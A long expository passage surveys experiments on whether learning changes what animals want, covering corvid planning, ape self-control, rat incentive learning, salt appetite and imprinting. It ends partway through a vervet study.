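A 2005 experiment by Clayton and colleagues shows most clearly that jays can learn not to store a food and still like it just as much. The jays could hide peanuts or wax worms, their favorite food. Before one group recovered its worms, the experimenters swapped them for worms soaked in something bitter. After two rounds, these jays were hiding fewer worms than peanuts, and by the fourth they had almost stopped hiding worms. Yet when they could eat either food fresh, they still chose worms almost every time.

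When one kind of food went bad, the jays also didn't hide less overall, but hid more peanuts instead. The stubborn jays studied by de Kort and colleagues persisted only when they had nowhere else to hide food. Jays seem to drop a bad option readily if they have another way to keep hiding food. An experiment that offered only worms, and spoiled them every time, would show whether jays can also stop hiding food.

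The delay before Western scrub-jays get their food back seems to have little effect on how much they hide. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, jays hid as much food when they would get it back after two days as when they would get it back after an hour. They may not have minded the longer wait, or they may not have represented the delay at all.

One jay experiment comes close to testing whether an inference can revise a drive. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Clayton let jays hide food while another jay watched, and later let them recover it in private. Jays that had stolen food before moved much of it to new places, where the watcher wouldn't know to look. Jays that had never stolen hardly did so. The birds never got to dig up the food they had moved, so moving it had not been rewarded. Emery and Clayton propose that jays that have stolen expect others to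 steal. The groups differed in one relevant experience, and the difference in their behavior fits an inference from it. But that difference was in how the jays protected their food, and nobody has reported a similar experiment in which an inference made food, or hiding it, matter less to the bird.

### Ravens that pick the right stone

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, used tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild, because critics could say that hiding food is an instinct that looks like planning. They modeled the tasks on experiments in which apes saved tools for later. They tested five birds, according to Spokane Public Radio's *ravens surprise scientists by showing they can plan* (2017).

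The ravens first learned to open a box of food with a stone. Later, the experimenters showed them the box without providing a stone, then took the box away. An hour later, they offered each raven a tray with the stone and several useless objects, and they brought the box back 15 minutes after the raven chose. According to Scientific American, the ravens picked the stone nearly 80 percent of the time and successfully used the tools they had picked 86 percent of the time. National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) reports that they succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time when they had to wait 17 hours for the box. They did almost as well with a token they could later exchange for food. They also passed up a small immediate treat to take the tool.

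Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues soon objected that the ravens might have picked the stone because it had so often led to food, without thinking about the box at all. Johan Lind tested this idea in a 2018 simulation, *What can associative learning do for planning?*. His model gives every object or situation S a learned value, w(S), which changes according to what comes next, S′:

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

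Here u(S′) is the built-in value of what comes next, such as food, and α sets the speed of learning. In a simplified case where food worth 1 comes straight after the stone and α is 0.1, twenty successful uses raise the stone's value from 0 to about 0.88, while a toy that leads to nothing stays at 0. A simulated raven that later sees both on a tray will tend to take the stone. The delay before the box returns makes no difference, because the simulated bird isn't choosing the stone to use it on the box.

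Simulated animals of this kind reproduced the results of the raven experiment and of an earlier experiment with great apes, including the differences between the two sets of results. As with the simulated jays, this does not rule out planning in the real birds.

The results of a later experiment are harder to explain as a general preference for one object. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), crows learned that different devices needed different tools. They watched an experimenter set up one of the devices and later chose a tool. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice to suit the device they had seen. But only four of nine crows had passed the training, and seeing a device might have reminded them of its usual tool without any plan to use it.

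The dispute about planning does little to settle whether thought changes wants. If the ravens planned, they reasoned about how to get food and went on wanting food. If Lind is right, the stone became valuable to them through repeated pairing with food, without any reasoning. In his equation, learning changes w but not u. For the raven experiment to show thought revising a want, the reasoning from the first explanation would have to produce the new value from the second, and neither side proposes that.

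### Waiting for better food

The ravens that passed up a treat for a tool were showing self-control, which researchers usually measure by offering poor food now or better food later. In *Waiting for a better possibility* (2022), Eurasian jays waited between 20 and 320 seconds, with an average of 72, for their favorite food when their second favorite was available at once. Jays tested with both alternatives waited longer when the immediate food was only their third favorite. The immediate food apparently kept tempting them, more strongly when they liked it more, and they suppressed that appetite to satisfy a stronger one.

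In a 2023 experiment, Eurasian jays stopped waiting for better food and took what was immediately available when rivals were present, while New Caledonian crows kept waiting. Anglia Ruskin University's *Jays jump in while crows hold out for the treat* relates this difference to how the birds live. Jays are more territorial and depend more on hidden food, so a jay that waits near a competitor may get nothing. The jays switched because they were less likely to get the better food, though they presumably liked it as much as before.

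Corvids can also hold back actions unrelated to taking food. The 2026 study *Switch costs reveal vocal-specific executive demands during flexible action selection in crows* describes how carrion crows can learn to call at one arbitrary signal, keep silent at another, and adjust when the signals swap meanings. The pigeons that lost grain by pecking couldn't stop, but a call is less closely tied to feeding than a peck, so comparing the two may overstate the crows' self-control. *Development of cognition in corvids*, also from 2026, lists seven corvid species that can wait for a better reward. Most of the birds tested were adults, however, and the paper names self-control among the main gaps in research on how corvid minds develop.

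The 2022 experiment also found that jays that did better on five problem-solving tasks tended to wait longer, so the cleverer jays were better at getting their favorite food. Nobody measured whether their preferences were easier to change, and the method would make this hard to detect because a test of waiting needs a bird with a steady preference. A test of tool use similarly needs a bird that wants the food. When Mango, the crow that built tools from four pieces, refused to take part in two trials, the experimenters attributed this to fluctuating motivation and waited until he was willing to work for food again.

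## Problem-solving and self-control tests in apes and monkeys

In some experiments with apes, an animal gets more food only if it holds back from the food in front of it, so the appetite that makes it take part also makes the task hard. These experiments show what apes and monkeys can do to control their appetites, while tests with tools mostly show what they can do to satisfy them.

### Tools kept for later

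During the First World War, Köhler watched captive chimpanzees on Tenerife fit two canes together to rake in fruit and stack boxes under hanging bananas. The fruit was always in view. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) recounts that Köhler thought it would be a greater achievement to prepare for something out of sight. He proposed a test that put the reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, and let the ape enter the two rooms only at different times.

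In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether apes would keep a tool they needed later. Five bonobos and five orangutans learned to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. The researchers then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from two suitable and six unsuitable tools, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, the apes came back with a suitable tool and got the treat about 30 percent of the time. An orangutan called Dokana brought the right tool nearly every time, and when she brought a wrong one, she altered it until it worked. After a 14-hour wait, Dokana returned with the right tool in 7 of 11 trials, and a bonobo called Kuno did so 8 times.

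Mulcahy and Call tested whether apes carried the tool simply because its link with food had made it attractive, as Lind suggested for the ravens' stone. They offered four apes a reward for bringing the tool back when there was no apparatus to use it on. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two never brought it and the other two seldom did. If the apes had been carrying the tool because they found it attractive, they should have brought it about as often as before.

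In 2008, Mathias and Helena Osvath tested whether apes would pass up an immediate treat for a tool they could use later. They taught two chimpanzees and an orangutan to drink fruit soup through a hose, and later offered each ape a choice between the hose and its favorite fruit about an hour before the soup was available. The apes took the hose more often than the fruit, according to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*. They also tended to choose an unfamiliar tool that would work like the hose over objects such as a toy car and a teddy bear.

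Tests with tokens are harder to interpret. Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck had often rewarded chimpanzees for handing over a particular object, but the chimpanzees failed to save it for an exchange an hour later. Osvath and Persson argue that animals that blindly collected whatever had brought them food would have taken the object. But their own chimpanzees and orangutans did save a trained object, so the earlier failure is weak evidence against blind collecting. Monkeys seem to find it harder to save objects for later. Osvath and Persson cite a study in which long-tailed macaques would not choose and carry a tool for later use without extensive step-by-step training.

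### Pointing at the smaller pile

In the reversed-reward task, an animal has to reach for the worse of two foods to get the better one. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, devised it for two chimpanzees. One chimpanzee chose between two amounts of candy, from one to six pieces each. The experimenter gave the chosen amount to the other chimpanzee and the remaining amount to the chooser, so a chooser that pointed at six candies instead of one received one.

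Neither chimpanzee could consistently choose the smaller amount, and both tended to choose the larger. Chimpanzees did the same in a later version in which the experimenter put the chosen candy back in the container, so the presence of a rival doesn't explain this. They were still choosing the larger amount after 400 trials.

Both original chimpanzees had learned Arabic numerals. When numerals replaced the candy, the chooser immediately began picking the smaller number and so received more candy. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found the same immediate shift in all the animals they tested.

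Boysen and Berntson suggest that the sight of candy provoked a response that interfered with what the chimpanzees knew. The chimpanzees may have learned the rule even while failing to follow it, much as the pigeon in Dayan and colleagues' model learns that it loses grain by pecking but pecks anyway. The best evidence for this is how quickly the chimpanzees improved with numerals, which left little time to learn the rule from them. The chimpanzees also generally did worse when the difference between the two amounts of candy was greater.

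In *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006) tested 18 apes: four chimpanzees, four bonobos, five gorillas and five orangutans. The apes first learned that three colored lids stood for zero, one and four raisins, and had to choose the larger amount without a mistake in three consecutive sessions. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that an ape always received the dish it had not chosen. Each ape had 30 sessions of 16 trials, in which it chose between one and four raisins or between zero and four, sometimes in open dishes and sometimes under the lids.

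In the first ten sessions, the apes as a group chose the larger amount more often than chance in every condition. By the last ten, six of them reliably chose the smaller amount in all four conditions. But seven still tended to point at four visible raisins when the alternative was an empty dish. The table shows how often each of five apes chose the smaller amount in the last ten sessions, as a percentage of trials.

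| Ape | 1 or 4, visible | 0 or 4, visible | 1 or 4, covered | 0 or 4, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra (chimpanzee) | 100 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Dokana (orangutan) | 72.5 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Kuno (bonobo) | 62.5 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| Frodo (chimpanzee) | 45 | 20 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Jahaga (chimpanzee) | 25 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

Each figure comes from 40 trials. Jahaga pointed at the visible empty dish only once, so she earned 4 raisins out of a possible 160, while Sandra earned 156. Individuals differed far more than species did. Kuno, one of the two apes that saved tools overnight, did at least as well with the tools as Dokana, the other, but beat chance in only one of the four conditions here. Two animals are limited evidence, but an ape that is good at preparing for a future meal can evidently still fail to point away from food in front of it.

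### Failing to hold back or failing to learn

An animal that keeps pointing at the larger pile may be unable to stop itself, or it may not have learned that pointing at the smaller pile earns it the larger one. The original task makes this rule hard to discover because even a mistake earns some candy. Alan Silberberg and Kazuo Fujita removed the reward for mistakes in a test where Japanese macaques chose between one raisin and four. The macaques failed when pointing at four still earned them one, but readily learned to point at one when pointing at four earned them nothing.

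An experiment by Jerald Kralik is stronger evidence against the idea that the animals can't hold back. His cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, failed when reaching for one piece of food brought them three and reaching for three brought nothing. They succeeded when reaching for one brought them just that one. The temptation was the same in both versions, so the tamarins could resist it. They apparently had trouble learning that choosing one would bring three.

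Rhesus macaques needed 1,087 trials on average to learn the standard task, and one needed 2,700. By contrast, two orangutans in another laboratory learned it in 7 and 14 sessions. Vlamings and colleagues point out that those orangutans, unlike most apes, had no strong preference for the larger amount at the start, so they had less to overcome.

The apes in Leipzig found it harder to choose correctly between zero and four raisins than between one and four, even though a mistake left them with nothing instead of one raisin. If they had only needed a clearer penalty to learn the rule, the empty dish should have helped. The result suggests that they were drawn to the larger amount, although they may also have been slow to discover that pointing at an empty dish brings food. The choice with the empty dish was also harder when lids covered the raisins, so the pull didn't depend entirely on seeing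 them.

The two explanations probably apply to different degrees in different animals. Boysen and Berntson's chimpanzees succeeded immediately with numerals, so they probably knew the rule. But they had much more training with numbers than the Leipzig apes, and Vlamings and colleagues suggest that this training may have hindered them with candy and helped them with numerals.

*Retesting reverse-reward performance in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella) after 16 years*, published by Sugimoto, Anderson and Kuroshima in March 2026, reports a retest of seven monkeys. In one condition, the monkeys were offered apple and a commercial pellet, and had to reach for the food they liked less to get the one they preferred. Two monkeys, Heiji and Kiki, had done this in 63 percent of trials as young adults, but did so in only about 22 percent in their late twenties. Either they had forgotten the rule or they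 could no longer hold back, and it is hard to tell which, even in animals that once succeeded. A younger monkey, Zinnia, improved from 37.5 to 66.5 percent between the ages of 6 and 23. No monkey succeeded in either study when the choice was between one and four pieces of the same food.

### Toys and candy

Waiting for food raises a further problem, because an animal may prefer the better option in advance and change its mind when the moment comes. In many species, the value of a reward falls with delay along a curve that is roughly hyperbolic. A common form of the curve is

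V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose an animal can have two candies at one moment or six candies six minutes later, and k is 1 per minute. When the two candies are available at once, they are worth 2 and the six are worth 6/7, or about 0.86, so the animal takes the two. Ten minutes earlier, the two were worth 2/11, or 0.18, and the six were worth 6/17, or 0.35, so it preferred to wait. An exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion every minute, would never produce this reversal. The reversal needs no change in how much the animal likes candy, since the same formula gives both answers.

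An animal with such preferences can gain by acting before the temptation arrives. In a 1974 experiment by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to remove the smaller, earlier reward from a later choice. The blog post *Chimpanzees use self distraction to cope with impulsivity* (2008) describes this experiment and a newer one in which Theodore Evans and Michael Beran gave chimpanzees a different way to cope with temptation.

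Evans and Beran (2007) tested four adult chimpanzees. Candies dropped into a container one at a time until the chimpanzee took them, which ended the supply. Live Science's *Leafing Through Magazines, Chimps Exhibit Self-Control* reports that a candy dropped every 30 seconds. The chimpanzees had toys, including magazines, in one condition and none in another. Scientific American's *Monkey See, Monkey Ignore* reports that they collected about 17 candies with toys and 11 without. At 30 seconds per candy, they waited roughly three minutes longer with toys.

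Evans and Beran added a third condition to test whether the chimpanzees played with toys to resist the candy, or played whenever they had toys and waited longer only because they were busy. In this condition, the chimpanzees had the toys and could see the candy accumulating but couldn't reach it, so they had nothing to resist. Three of the four handled the toys more when they could reach the candy. Evans and Beran concluded that the chimpanzees used the toys to make themselves less susceptible to temptation.

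The anthropologist Brian Hare suggested in BioEd Online's *Chimps practise self control* that self-distraction may help low-ranking chimpanzees pass the time while they wait for a turn at the best fruit. The tactic could have begun that way, but boredom alone doesn't explain why the three chimpanzees played more when the candy was within reach. Excitement might explain it, if candy within reach makes a chimpanzee restless and restlessness makes it pick things up. The toys would then still help it wait, even though it didn't pick them up for that purpose. In *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?*, chimpanzees waiting for candy did not use a partner as a distraction, although playing with a companion would seem to offer a similar escape. They may therefore have a limited tactic involving objects rather than a general understanding of how to manage temptation.

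Dogs behave similarly without toys. In *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success*, dogs that moved away from the food, lay down or looked elsewhere were more likely to wait for a better reward. The study doesn't show whether looking away helped them wait or whether calmer dogs did both.

How long an animal waits also depends on how much it cares about the reward. Rosati and colleagues (2007) offered chimpanzees and people a small amount of food immediately or a larger amount after a delay. According to *What animals do not do or fail to find*, chimpanzees waited two minutes for the larger amount in about 70 percent of choices, and people did so in about 20 percent. People waited more often when the reward was money. The food test therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees have more self-control than people in general, and comparisons between other species need the same caution.

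This problem affects recent comparisons of many species. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, distinguish strategic self-control, such as giving up a reward now for a better one later, from merely stopping a movement or switching habits. They conclude from a broad sample of mammals and birds that only monkeys and apes have the strategic kind, and suggest that it is rare because an animal has to model two views of the world at once without confusing them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the jays that waited more than a minute on average for their favorite food. *Brown Lemurs Can Master the Qualitative Version of the Reverse-Reward Contingency* reports that two lemurs, which are primates but neither monkeys nor apes, learned to choose the worse food and applied the rule to new pairs of foods. Whether these results contradict the conclusion depends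 largely on which tests count as strategic.

The sample of species is also uneven. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, found tests of 34 primate species, but rhesus macaques appeared in 14 papers and chimpanzees in 10. According to the review, we can't tell whether rhesus macaques are typical even of other macaques.

### Puzzles without food

Toys can compete with candy for a chimpanzee's attention only if the chimpanzee wants to handle them. Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer studied this desire in rhesus monkeys in *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950). They put mechanical puzzles in the cages of four monkeys for 12 days, with no food, water or other reward for taking them apart. Four other monkeys had the same puzzles already taken apart. When the researchers tested both groups, the monkeys that had been given assembled puzzles were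 much better at taking them apart.

The researchers concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate objects, separate from hunger and thirst. The monkeys kept working on the puzzle and improved without any food, as an animal does when it explores. This is evidence against the objection that handling things had become attractive through a lifetime of getting food by hand. Adding food to the puzzle also tended to disrupt their performance. Food should have helped if the monkeys had been working in the hope of getting it, though it might have disrupted their work simply by exciting them.

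The experiment was small, but its result is consistent with the behavior of young crows, which handled twigs before twigs had brought them food. These animals seem to want to work on problems for their own sake. That adds to the list of built-in goals, but it doesn't show that problem solving creates or changes such goals, since the monkeys presumably wanted to handle the puzzles before they learned to open them.

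A drive of this kind would also explain how the toys helped. The chimpanzees may have resisted the candy by acting on another desire, much as Hume thought people resist a violent passion with the help of a calm one.

### What the waiting chimpanzee wants

A chimpanzee that plays with toys while candy piles up is putting off eating so that it can eat more, and it eventually takes the candy. Its appetite for candy is the reason it waits. Sandra also suppressed a response to food in order to get more of it when she pointed at an empty dish to get four raisins.

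Self-distraction is the best candidate for an animal changing how strongly it wants something. A chimpanzee that turns to a magazine when candy comes within reach may be weakening its urge to take the candy, whereas holding still would only suppress the urge. If it turns to the magazine because it has noticed that the candy bothers it less when it plays, it has weakened its own desire for a reason. This resembles a person acting on a desire about their own desires, such as a wish to be less tempted.

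Even on this generous reading, the change lasts only as long as the distraction, and the chimpanzee makes it to get candy. The chimpanzee also needn't have any view about its own wants, since it could have learned that waiting is less unpleasant with a toy in its hands, just as a rat learns which lever brings food. In a better test, chimpanzees would get less candy if they distracted themselves. Suppose some chimpanzees had evidence that a favorite candy would later make a companion ill, and they played with toys to keep themselves from eating it even when waiting earned them no extra candy. If they kept avoiding the candy when it was freely available, and chimpanzees without that evidence did not, it would be much harder to explain their behavior as a way of getting more to eat.

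The apes that succeeded at the reversed-reward task might also have come to like the smaller dish. Vlamings and colleagues suggest that these apes had learned to associate the color for zero or one raisin with getting four. In that case, the color gained value from the raisins that followed it, much as the lever gained value for the sign-tracking rats, while the apes' taste for raisins stayed the same.

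One capuchin's food preference did show a lasting change in these experiments. Heiji, one of the two capuchins whose performance declined, preferred apple to pellets at 13 and pellets to apple at 29. Sugimoto and colleagues swapped the two foods in his test and continued. Age, teeth or 16 years of laboratory meals could have changed his preference, but he still liked one food enough to keep reaching for it when doing so meant losing it.

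## Learning experiments that change what animals want

Heiji's taste in food changed over 16 years of ordinary laboratory life, so it is hard to say what changed it. Experimenters have often succeeded in deliberately changing what an animal wants by altering its bodily state, upbringing or company. Their results are the best evidence that animals' wants are less rigid than the pigs' rooting might suggest. But when an animal starts seeking something new, it may have the same drive with a different object. It may also keep seeking something only out of habit, after the original reason has gone.

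### Rats that work for food they do not want

In 1992, Balleine found that rats trained to press a lever for food when hungry press less when full only if they had also eaten that food on a full stomach before training began. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes how he trained hungry rats to press for food pellets, let some of them eat as much as they liked, and then tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. Full rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry pressed as much as rats that were still hungry.

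The same thing happens in reverse. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022), rats that learned to press a lever for food when full do not press more the first time they are hungry at the lever. They press more only after eating that food while hungry.

Lopez and colleagues found a similar pattern with thirst. Their 32 rats spent six days alternating between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half tasted a flavored drink only on thirsty days, and the other half only on days with plenty of water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. After the last session, half of each group got free access to water again, and the next day every rat had 30 minutes with the lever but no drink. The table shows how much each group of eight rats pressed, as a percentage of its presses in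 the last training session.

| State in which the rats first tasted the drink | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53 | 107 |
| Not thirsty | 66 | 40 |

Rats that had only tasted the drink while thirsty kept pressing for it when they were not thirsty. The researchers compared the group that pressed at 40 percent with the other three groups combined and found a significant difference. This comparison makes the result look clearer than it is, because some of the thirsty rats pressed only slightly more, at 53 percent.

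The second experiment is more convincing because each rat served as its own comparison. Thirty-six rats earned one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. They had earlier tasted one drink when thirsty and the other when not. Once they had free access to water, they cut back more on the action that had earned the drink they tasted when not thirsty. A general loss of energy would have reduced both actions equally, so the rats must have known which action led to which drink.

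This is the incentive learning that Balleine and Dickinson also found after making rats ill. It suggests that hunger affects a rat's decision whether to work for food through a record of how good the food was when the rat last ate it in a similar state. *An Interface Problem*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson and Balleine's conclusion that this process has "liberated" goal-directed actions "from the tyranny of primary motivation". In these experiments, a rat freed in this way works hard for food it doesn't want. The record itself depends on the drive, since food is better to a hungry rat, so the drive still sets the food's value, but after a delay.

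Rats can adjust to some changes of state without a lesson of this kind. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to get sucrose with one action and salt water with another. As soon as they were hungry, they favored the sucrose action. Researchers have no agreed rule for predicting which changes rats will adjust to at once.

How hunger affects an action seems to depend on how close the action is to the food. The blog post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* notes that in Balleine's experiment, a rat had to press a lever and then open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry, and were now full, pressed the lever often but did not open the flap. Rats that had trained when full, and were now hungry, pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Hunger governed flap opening directly, but it governed lever pressing only after further experience.

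In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan describes the same pattern in rats that had to perform two actions in order. Feeding them reduced the second action immediately, but it reduced the first only if they had previously eaten the pellets when full. These results agree with the experiments in which illness first reduced the action nearest the sucrose.

Even the connection between hunger and eating depends partly on experience. Burton and Balleine cite studies in which young rats going without food for the first time ate much less than they needed, and rat pups looked for food when hungry only if they had eaten while hungry before. Pups also had to learn to look for water when thirsty. A hungry pup presumably has the same bodily need as a hungry adult, but it has to learn what satisfies that need. An observer could easily mistake this learning for the pup acquiring a new drive.

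### Salt that becomes attractive at first need

Salt is different, because rats that suddenly lack it seem to know what they need. In 1968, the psychologists E. E. Krieckhaus and George Wolf trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for fluid. Three groups got solutions of different sodium salts, one got potassium chloride, one calcium chloride and one plain water (Spector, 2015, *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*). Krieckhaus and Wolf then depleted all the rats of sodium for the first time, gave them unlimited water, and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing.

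Among the sodium-depleted rats, those that had earned sodium in training pressed two to three times as much as those that had not. Two other groups, trained with table salt or water, were not depleted, and they pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never earned sodium. The extra pressing therefore required both a need for sodium and a memory of where it had come from. No rat could have learned during the test that salt now tasted good.

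In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) produced a more dramatic change by starting with something the rats hated. A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The 12 rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

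After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce the signals of severe sodium loss. The next day, they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as they had before. When the researchers later brought back the squirts of salt water, which the rats now enjoyed, the lever did not become more attractive.

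After the rats then had free access to salt for five days, their liking for the lever partly reversed, although they had not tasted the very salty water again. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats short of sodium similarly preferred a compartment where they had once drunk salt water, while normal rats preferred one where they had drunk plain water. When the researchers swapped which group was short of sodium, the rats' preferences reversed too.

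A running average of past experience cannot explain this. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that such an average would have been firmly negative, because every squirt of salt water had been unpleasant. They think the rats remembered what the lever predicted, namely a salty taste, and valued that taste afresh in their new state. Robinson and Berridge describe the adjustment with a formula. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is

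value now = r + log κ

Here r is the value the rat learned earlier, and κ represents its current bodily state. In the state in which it learned, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the value doesn't change. If r is −2 and a lack of salt raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the value becomes about +3. The formula doesn't explain why the need for salt raised only the salt lever's value. For that to happen, the rat has to know which taste each lever signals.

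Rats' understanding of salt and food may not differ as much as these experiments suggest. Robinson and Berridge mention experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not do more of an action that had earned them salt. In Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment, the lever was both the thing to press and a signal for salt, so the rats may have pressed it because it had become attractive, as sign-tracking rats do. Timing could also matter. Robinson and Berridge's salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Balleine's rats still had to walk to the food and open the flap. The blog post proposes that inborn circuits respond to what the rat expects to happen within seconds, and that the signal reaching them fades quickly when more steps separate the rat from the reward.

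Salt may also be special. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* notes that no other food is known to punish or reward depending on the body's state. Rats that are short of sodium lick a salt solution vigorously within seconds of first tasting it, and Spector reports that they respond almost identically to lithium salts. Lithium chloride is the poison that put rats off sucrose, so the appetite evidently responds to a taste that usually indicates sodium.

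Some evidence suggests that this appetite also needs experience. In *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite*, rats injected with aldosterone, a hormone that signals sodium loss, drank more salt water only if they had previously spent some time without it. If that result is right, the appetite develops through the ordinary experience of running short of salt, as Lehrman would have expected.

Robinson and Berridge's rats nevertheless come close to forming a new want by inference, since the lever's appeal came from combining a remembered taste with a present need. But the drive itself was not revised, because an injection created the need and the appeal faded once the rats had enough sodium. These rats had never needed sodium before, and their appetite for salt worked as it always does.

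### Reward as getting closer to a set point

These reversals look less strange if what stays constant in an animal is a rule for valuing things, and the values themselves vary. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a rule of this kind. They describe the animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as its blood sugar, temperature and water balance. Each quantity h has a set point s, which is the level the body tries to maintain. They use "drive" for the size of the animal's total need at a given moment, and define it as a kind of distance from the set points:

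D = (|s<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>|<sup>n</sup> + |s<sub>2</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>|<sup>n</sup> + …)<sup>1/m</sup>

The numbers m and n determine how quickly the need grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward from eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the need:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10, a meal adds 2, and no other quantity is out of place. With m = 2 and n = 4, the need D is the square of the distance from the set point. A very hungry animal at 4 is 6 below the set point, so its need is 36. The meal brings it to 6 and cuts the need to 16, which gives a reward of 20. For an animal at 8, the same meal cuts the need from 4 to 0 and gives a reward of only 4. For an animal already at 10, the meal creates a need of 4, so the reward is −4 and eating becomes unpleasant.

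Other needs also affect the meal's value. If the very hungry animal is just as far from its set point for water, the meal lowers its total need from about 50.9 to 39.4, so the reward is about 11.5 instead of 20. This fits the finding that a strong need of one kind reduces interest in things that satisfy another.

Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates what food will do for it from the taste and smell, because it has to act before it has digested anything. They use this to explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. It also explains an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water delivered to the mouth, but not for water delivered directly to the stomach, although both relieve thirst.

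In this model, a learner revises its estimates of what foods contain and which actions produce them, but nothing it learns alters the set points or the numbers m and n. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets these values. The model therefore assumes fixed ends, as the work on optimal reward functions does. Under it, an unchanging rule can make the same meal delicious at noon and revolting an hour later, so a change in what an animal seeks is weak evidence that its basic motives have changed.

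The theory fits the experiments unevenly. If the animal predicts how food will affect it and checks this against its current state, it should adjust at once, as the salt-deprived rats did. If it stores the reward it got from each action last time, it should adjust slowly, as Balleine's rats did. The theory allows both kinds of learner, so it can accommodate either result. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a later extension to salt appetite, also acknowledges that it is unclear how to observe the function that turns bodily states into needs.

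### Illness and the taste of food

Taste aversion is the simplest way to redirect a drive, as in the rats that lost their taste for sucrose after becoming ill. It often forms after one experience, even if the illness begins hours later. Most other learning requires the consequence to follow within seconds.

John Garcia showed that animals are also selective about which cues they associate with harm. In an experiment that Garcia (1981) recalls, hungry rats ate pellets that differed in size or taste, and then received either a shock or a treatment that made them ill. The shocked rats learned to avoid pellets by size but not by taste, while the rats that became ill learned to avoid them by taste but not by size. A rat that reasoned from the evidence should have been able to learn all four connections. Rats apparently inherit a strong expectation that food causes sickness through something they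 can taste. This expectation is usually correct, but the rats in the laboratory could not drop it when it was wrong.

The aversion can also conflict with what the animal is trying to do. The blog post retells Dickinson's account of a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon, drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt sick only when he came close enough to see the melons, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. He had made his plan based on how good watermelon had been the day before, and he did not discover the aversion until he carried the plan out. The wine was more likely than the melon to have made him sick, but he had developed the aversion to melon before he could consider the cause.

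### Lambs raised by goats

In sexual imprinting, early experience, usually of a parent, determines which animals an individual later finds attractive as mates. This changes the object of a drive before the drive is active. In 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues reported an experiment in which sheep mothers raised newborn goats and goat mothers raised newborn lambs. The young animals lived in mixed groups, so they also met plenty of their own species.

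Males raised by a foster mother of another species grew up to strongly prefer socializing and mating with females of her species. After three years of living only with their own species, they still had this preference. Females had a weaker preference for the foster species, and under the same conditions they reverted to preferring their own within a year or two.

Male sheep and goats raised by the other species were as interested in mating as other males but preferred the foster species, so the drive seems to have survived intact with an unusual object. They did not learn this preference from rewarding matings, because they had it before they mated. It also did not help them reproduce, since sheep and goats very rarely produce living young together. The preference had still not changed after three years, which suggests that the males could not revise what they wanted in light of the results.

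A male's preference could be influenced while he was young and then became very hard to shift. It was therefore both learned and fixed, but an experiment on only lambs or only adults would have shown just one of these. Selection may have favored this arrangement because a young animal's mother is nearly always of the right species, which makes her a good guide to whom to court later.

### Vervets that eat the local color

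The company of others can also change which food an adult animal wants. In a study published in 2013, Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten tested 109 wild vervet monkeys in four groups in South Africa. They gave each group two boxes of corn, one dyed pink and the other blue, and made one of the colors taste bitter. Two groups learned to eat pink corn and two learned to eat blue. Several months later, the researchers offered both colors again, this time with neither bitter.

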